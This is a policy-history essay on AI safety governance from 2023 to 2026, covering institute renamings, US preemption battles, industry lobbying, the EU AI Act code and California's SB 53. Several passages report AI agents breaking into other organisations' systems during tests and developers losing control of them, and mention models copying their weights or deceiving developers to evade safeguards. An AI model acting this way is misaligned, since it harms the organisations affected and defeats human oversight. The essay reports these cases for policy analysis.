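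CAISI kept its place within NIST, the standards agency, and became the industry's main contact in the government for testing. Its tasks fall into two groups. Some continued what the old institute had done:

- making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
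- writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems;
- developing methods of evaluation with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

Others treated AI as a contest between states:

- comparing American and adversary systems, and assessing how far other countries adopt foreign AI;
- looking for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI;
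- representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

Loss of control is on neither list. CAISI had to examine only adversaries' systems for covert behaviour, although American models could also deceive their users. The word "demonstrable" also makes loss of control harder to include, because nobody can demonstrate that people will lose control of a system until it has at least begun to escape them. NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that Trump had not yet rescinded, also covered malicious acts by models themselves, so CAISI still had a broader instruction than the one the commerce secretary announced. Seven weeks after the announcement, the AI Action Plan assigned research on controlling AI systems to the Pentagon's research agency.

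Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article published by the Harvard Kennedy School that the new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. The trade publication MeriTalk concluded that Lutnick would not abandon safety concerns. A slide that NIST (2025) showed its advisory committee that month presented the change as a new name, a role as industry's contact and continued existence within the agency, and did not include Lutnick's remark about censorship.

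MacKenzie was right about the tests the centre would run. Carvao was right about the purpose that political leaders gave it, but attached too much importance to its name. Members of Congress had been trying to drop the word "safety" before Trump took office. Axios reported that a bipartisan bill from Republican representative Jay Obernolte to set up a centre for AI "advancement" had cleared a committee in 2024. Supporters of the institute could therefore see a new name as a concession that would keep it open.

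Lutnick's statement gives no budget or staff figures, so it doesn't show whether CAISI had enough people to do everything on its list. CAISI was still testing models in July 2026, when it and the British institute published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### The two cases compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
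| Who made the change | A minister seven months into the job, who had inherited the institute and kept it | The commerce secretary of a new president from the other party |
| Reason given | The name should match the institute's work on serious risks | Censorship and regulation had held innovators back |
| Removed | Bias, which moved elsewhere in the department | Loss of control, by omission |
| Added | Criminal misuse, closer defence ties | Comparing rival countries' AI, resisting foreign regulation |
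| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | In the letter to Parliament and much of the research | Not among the tasks |
| Legal powers over developers | Planned in 2024, then not mentioned | None, and none planned |
| Money and staff | Yearly budget and staff numbers published, staff growing | No figures in the announcement |

The British case mostly fits the explanation that officials changed their wording but not their work. Kyle had been in charge of the institute since Labour took office, and Hogarth and Leung had both joined it under Sunak's government. They continued the same work. Ritchie and colleagues' suggestion that Britain wanted its language to match its allies' is plausible, because the announcement came three days after Vance's speech and the refusal to sign the Paris statement. But it does not explain why Kyle gave up on the legal footing, a decision about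 policy, not language.

In Washington, new officials rejected their predecessors' vocabulary and dropped loss of control from the list of risks, while agreeing with them about weapons and hacking. The new framing therefore only partly replaced the old one. The officials could have closed the institute, but they told it to keep testing frontier models for the dangers that both parties recognised. Downs would have expected the institute to survive, but he would not have predicted that people who disliked it would give it new instructions.

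### The dispute over "security"

Critics of the British change objected mainly to what the new word left out. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worried that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Security usually means protection against somebody, such as a spy or an enemy state. Safety also covers accidents, bad design and unintended harm, such as that caused by the faulty health-plan algorithm in Harris's London speech. A body that looks only for attackers could miss such harm.

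The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, made a different objection. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that officials could apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and declare these systems fit for use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators with no industry partnerships.

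*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the full argument, which depends on the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. He suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, or 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. He thought engineers should calculate the risk and society should decide, through its elected institutions, how much of it to accept.

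Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no such decision has taken place for AI. Companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own risk tolerances, which they justify by a supposed arms race with China and by speculative existential risks. They have also borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and loosened their meaning, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism". The armed forces might then adopt AI systems that would fail the tests for any other military equipment, and so weaken the national security that these tolerances were meant to protect.

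Khlaaf and Myers West blame the people who campaigned about existential risk as much as those who talk about a race, so their argument is not a defence of the 2023 turn. It would have applied to the British institute under Sunak too, and a return to the old name would not satisfy them.

Hogarth replied in the press release that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security" and that it had built a team to evaluate serious risks to the public. Kyle likewise told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's published work largely supports their account, but its founding paper states that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and lists harm to society among its four priorities. Kyle dropped a commitment that mattered to people who cared about bias, though the institute had never done much to honour it.

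Hogarth's answer is less convincing about the word "security" itself. The word describes the institute's work on loss of control worst, because that danger involves no attacker unless one counts the model. Most of the research published after the renaming that goes beyond misuse concerns loss of control. The new name therefore hid part of what the institute did, and a future minister who wanted to end its alignment research could cite the name as a reason.

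The institute had no thresholds to weaken. Under its founding paper it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and Ilott and Leung repeated in 2024 that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Governments had planned at Seoul to agree on thresholds but let the project lapse in Paris, the same week that Kyle changed the institute's name. The Commons business committee came to agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that elected institutions have never decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. In November 2026 it put the missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, and concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must make those decisions itself.

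## How AI developers went from welcoming regulation to seeking federal preemption

In 2023 Sunak argued that leaders had to take frontier risk seriously, partly because so many developers were warning about it themselves. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further than most. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He wanted the burden to fall on companies like OpenAI and Google, and to spare start-ups and open-source projects. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month, and in July Anthropic's Amodei asked senators for a regime of testing and auditing. But Google preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, and IBM's witness at Altman's hearing opposed a new one. OpenAI was also less keen on rules that were close to passing. In June, Time published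 documents showing that the company had lobbied the EU to treat general-purpose models more lightly in its AI Act.

### California's SB 1047

The first American bill to test these positions was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024 in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. The bill was milder than the licensing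 agency Altman had described, because companies would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener opposing his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the risks concerned national security. Meta objected that developers of open models could not control what other people did with them. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, accused Altman of inconsistency: "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

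Anthropic instead offered in July to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener accepted much of this, which weakened the bill, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would also have covered, said California should probably pass it.

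Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Altman could still say he had been consistent, because the agency he described in 2023 was federal. Settling this requires knowing what OpenAI asked for once federal rules were under discussion.

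### What the companies asked Washington for

In March 2025, AI developers responded to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily share information and give the federal government access to their models, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, in return for relief from state laws. The company counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned that complying with burdensome ones would help China. Google also asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier models. Meta mostly defended open-source models, which it called essential to winning the race against China.

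Anthropic, by contrast, did not ask for relief from state laws in its submission. It told the White House to expect extremely capable systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked it to keep the institute and expand government testing for threats to national security. It shared the other companies' worry about China but used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

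On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again in the Senate, before a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican who favoured light rules. He said that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He asked for a single light-touch federal framework and said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. The approval requirement he opposed was close to the federal licensing he had proposed two years earlier. A preference for federal over state law can therefore explain Kwon's letter but not Altman's opposition to federal approval.

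### How preemption works

Federal preemption means that a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The U.S. Constitution puts federal law above state law, so Congress can override the states explicitly or by passing a statute that a state law contradicts. Congress can also choose whether a federal standard is a minimum that states may exceed or the only standard allowed.

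Suppose California requires developers to report a dangerous incident within 15 days, and Congress passes a law that allows 30. If the federal rule is a minimum, developers in California still have 15 days. If it replaces state rules, they have 30. Congress could also bar California from enforcing its rule without setting a federal one, and then developers there would not have to report.

House Republicans chose that last design. On 11 May 2025, three days after Altman's testimony, they published a clause for Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like anything else, such as those against fraud. But it would have stopped states from enforcing any future version of SB 1047 or rules against discrimination by hiring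 software.

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions concern money, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter, five-year version with him and then abandoned it. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

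That margin makes opposition look stronger than it was. Once the compromise had failed, supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to strike it too. The objections were also mostly about issues other than frontier risk. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and Tennessee's musicians, whose voices state law protects from imitation, and Republican governors defended the states' right to legislate. The vote is good evidence that senators did not want to stop states from regulating AI, but it is little evidence of their views on bioweapons or loss of control.

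Amodei was the only head of a leading laboratory to campaign against the moratorium. In the New York Times in June 2025 he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed that Congress require developers to publish their safety policies and test results. He accepted that such a law could override state laws. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. The bill required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. Newsom signed SB 53 that month.

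### The executive order and the federal bills

Republican leaders revived preemption in late 2025 and considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but gave up. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. Because a president can't repeal a state law by order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and agencies to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. It also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety or a state's own purchases of AI.

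The federal bills of 2026 combined preemption with duties on developers. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had worked on the 2024 bill to establish an AI centre, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models but left states free to regulate how people use them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the example of a California law, which the draft would have blocked, that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. According to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), CAISI would be the lead agency, and state attorneys general could see companies' confidential reports and help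 enforce the law.

Industry, labour and civil society groups all objected to the draft. It appeared soon after Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, which added to the state law the draft would override. The Institute for Law & AI judged it the best federal attempt so far, but advised Congress to pass it only with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

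Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), larger developers have greater duties under the bill, which include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, praised it for replacing a patchwork with uniform standards. Capitol Releases records that the sponsors narrowed the preemption and that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

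Senate negotiators were working on something stronger by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Federal duties in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
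| Executive order, December 2025 | Those that officials judge too burdensome | None until Congress acts | Trump signed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety rules under CAISI | Sponsors revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Fewer than in the June draft | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Before the House |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care; government can block a model | Under negotiation |

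Congress had still not enacted a frontier AI law in November 2026, when Amodei published an outline of what one should contain. The Senate draft comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023 because it would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

### The money

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the American watchdog Campaign Legal Center, estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not name their donors, ahead of the November 2026 elections. Much of that money did not go toward a race. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites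 a tracker that counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 seats in Congress.

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light rules and a national standard that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors who had attacked Biden's order in 2024, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

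The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its founders include Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so that group's criticism of preemption comes from a participant in the contest. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

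The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law similar to SB 53. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that both networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have defeated Bores without gaining a vote against regulation.

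Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In those races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

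### Why the companies wanted preemption

Companies usually explain this shift by pointing to the patchwork of state laws, and the concern has some merit. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so a single large state can in effect set the rules for every other state. But state rules on frontier models vary less than any other part of state AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same four measures, including a written safety framework, recur in American state bills and in foreign laws. Solving the patchwork problem would also require a federal standard, which the moratorium did not include. A company troubled mainly by inconsistency would have opposed the moratorium and offered to accept preemption in return for a national rule, as Anthropic did.

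Competition with China seems to have changed how companies made their case more than what they wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025, and two months later nearly all the submissions to the White House cited the race with China. But Altman had raised the same concern in 2023 while asking for licences, and Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from it about testing. The rivalry therefore made preemption easier to defend in Washington but did not make it necessary.

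Trump's election probably also affected the companies' requests. Altman appeared beside Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025 to announce the Stargate data centre project, and asking for fewer rules fitted the order Trump signed two days later. Companies that disagreed could face public criticism from the administration, as when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". But OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president and Harris was running to succeed him, so its resistance to binding rules cannot have begun as an attempt to please Trump.

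The remaining explanation, that supporting regulation in 2023 required no sacrifice, fits OpenAI best. Nobody had drafted a licensing law when Altman proposed one, and the licensing framework that two senators published that autumn never became law. OpenAI praised hypothetical rules but resisted or tried to soften specific ones in Brussels and Sacramento. CSIS's review of the states supports the same explanation for the industry as a whole, because the strictest bills failed and the ones that passed were modest and mirrored what companies already did. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is also weaker evidence of conviction, since the company was already publishing a safety framework. But Anthropic did give up some goodwill in the White House by opposing the moratorium in the summer of 2025, when Washington had little interest in frontier risk, and that is better evidence of conviction than anything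 a developer said in 2023.

In May 2025 Altman objected to the burden of rules, so none of this shows that he had stopped believing frontier AI was dangerous. But officials in 2023 had cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act. By 2025 most of the same developers were asking officials to hold back, which gave anyone who wanted to retreat a respectable reason to do so.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames the change in mood on some of the "least sensible voices", who he says rose to the top when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. He thinks a backlash was inevitable. Alarmist posts on social media may have irritated politicians, but SB 1047's opponents mainly argued about liability, open models and federal authority.

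### The call to slow down

By June 2026 Amodei was complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics could not keep pace with AI. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry itself to slow down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the July attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

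He had never supported a pause before. He wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and compared studying their alignment to doing experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology. Now, he thought, even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
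2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei published the essay on the morning of 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses over the next nine hours. Musk, who had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

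Sacks, by then out of government, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for Washington, and said that otherwise people would know it was "another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was itself preparing to sell shares. He was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not think the industry should police itself. Berkowitz suggested that, with elections 51 days away and legislators eager to act, putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

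The companies replied that none of them could safely stop alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each could in theory slow its own models at any time, but that competition had driven much of the progress. Amodei also thought American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allowed, because otherwise those developers would pull ahead. His critics tended to overlook this limit.

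### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to restrain competition and so reduced what subscribers get for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Customers would have a similar complaint if four carmakers agreed to postpone their new models for a year, even if the carmakers said they needed the time to improve the brakes.

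American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on such restraint, but each may slow down by itself, and competitors may generally lobby the government together. The plaintiffs accept both points, so their case depends on whether four executives who publicly endorsed an idea on the same day had agreed to do so. Courts usually require more evidence than similar behaviour. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement helps to show a motive, but the employees were asking the government to support a global effort, and the plaintiffs say companies are entitled to make such requests.

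Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Republicans gave them little help. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and asked why executives wanted regulation that would bankrupt them.

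Supporting restraint in September 2026 thus brought a lawsuit and the president's hostility, neither of which Altman had faced in 2023. Altman's words alone still don't show what he believes, because a "federal framework" could mean the licences he proposed in 2023 or the light regulation he asked for in 2025. The decision to postpone OpenAI's share sale is firmer evidence of his views, though a company can have several reasons to stay private.

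In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more detailed proposal for a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also limit the general pace of the frontier and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies also encouraged. Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

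## Frontier-risk rules that went ahead in Europe and the American states

By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York each had a law on frontier models, while Britain and the American federal government had none. China's Communist Party was writing about AI escaping human control more bluntly than it had in 2023. Inertia could explain part of this, because a law passed in one year sets deadlines for the next two, and officials can meet them just by keeping to the schedule. A law proposed in 2025, when Washington and London had largely stopped talking about catastrophe, is stronger evidence that its backers believed in the risk.

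### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared and settled the text in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists risks from weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, along with bias and disinformation.

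The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, and the European Commission estimated that training such a model would cost tens of millions of euros. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of these models have to:

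- evaluate them, including by attacking them to find their flaws;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, sale and use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the models and the hardware they run on from intruders.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them.

### The Code of Practice

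Article 55 leaves most practical questions open, such as which risks to test for and what counts as "without undue delay". In the autumn of 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to answer these questions in a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, which they must obey whether or not they sign.

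The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers systemic risk and requires signatories to always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Before releasing a model, a company must send the AI Office a report justifying why it considers the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

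Companies must file a first incident report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a cybersecurity breach.

Signatories to the code promise not to go ahead with a model if its risks are not acceptable. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself and must justify its definition to the AI Office. The code came closer than anything else in 2025 to the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul, but it did not set any.

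The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral also signed, although it had ignored the deadline from Seoul. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55, but has to prove its compliance in some other way.

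The Act dates from the 2023 turn, but the experts wrote the code during the retreat. From the long list of risks in Recital 110, they chose loss of control, which the Paris statement had left out five months earlier, over disinformation or bias, which politicians preferred by then. The experts were not office-holders, so their choice is weaker evidence of official belief, but the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, both endorsed the code.

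### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where discussions are not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026).

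The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100. They pointed out that the British institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had been better at recruiting.

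Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Many concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how developers prevented "humans or AI" from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The requests went out a few weeks after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but they may not have been a reaction, because legislators had set the August start date for the office's powers two years earlier.

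The Commission's next steps were more clearly a response. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its panel of 60 scientific advisers to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

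Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these break-ins, which happened during tests, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and the code's signatories promised to manage risk both before and after release. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when it was tested. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest during testing, when developers lost control of their agents in 2026.

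Virkkunen seems to take the danger seriously without accepting everything the companies say about it. She told reporters that warnings of human extinction could be marketing, but that companies should not sell a system they call very dangerous (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). She thought the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and expected worse ones later, such as help with biological weapons.

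### What Brussels withdrew and delayed

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason. The directive, proposed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. This might have helped, for example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring program.

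The withdrawal had little to do with frontier risk. The directive would not have required anyone to test a model, and its rules on evidence covered only uses of AI classified as high-risk under the Act. A 2024 study for the European Parliament had suggested extending the directive to general-purpose models, so the withdrawal did remove one possible way to hold frontier developers liable. But the EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies from 9 December 2026.

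The "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postpones the rules on "high-risk" AI, but this is not a retreat on frontier risk. The Act defines "high-risk" by where people use a system, such as in recruitment, schools or medical devices, and not by how capable it is. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The omnibus slightly expands those powers by making the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

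The Commission could have delayed the frontier rules too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and four months later it proposed a delay for high-risk uses only. This is better evidence of belief than the enforcement date, because officials were already looking for rules to relax and did not relax the frontier rules. They may also have had a practical reason, since the code was ready but the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late.

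### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must also send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which would include some that are not sold outside the company.

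Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as one. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a case where a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards can also count. The European code would require companies to report a serious breach of this kind within five days.

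Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, began working on this subject with an outline bill in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing power. He added the safety rules in July, soon after the US Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI.

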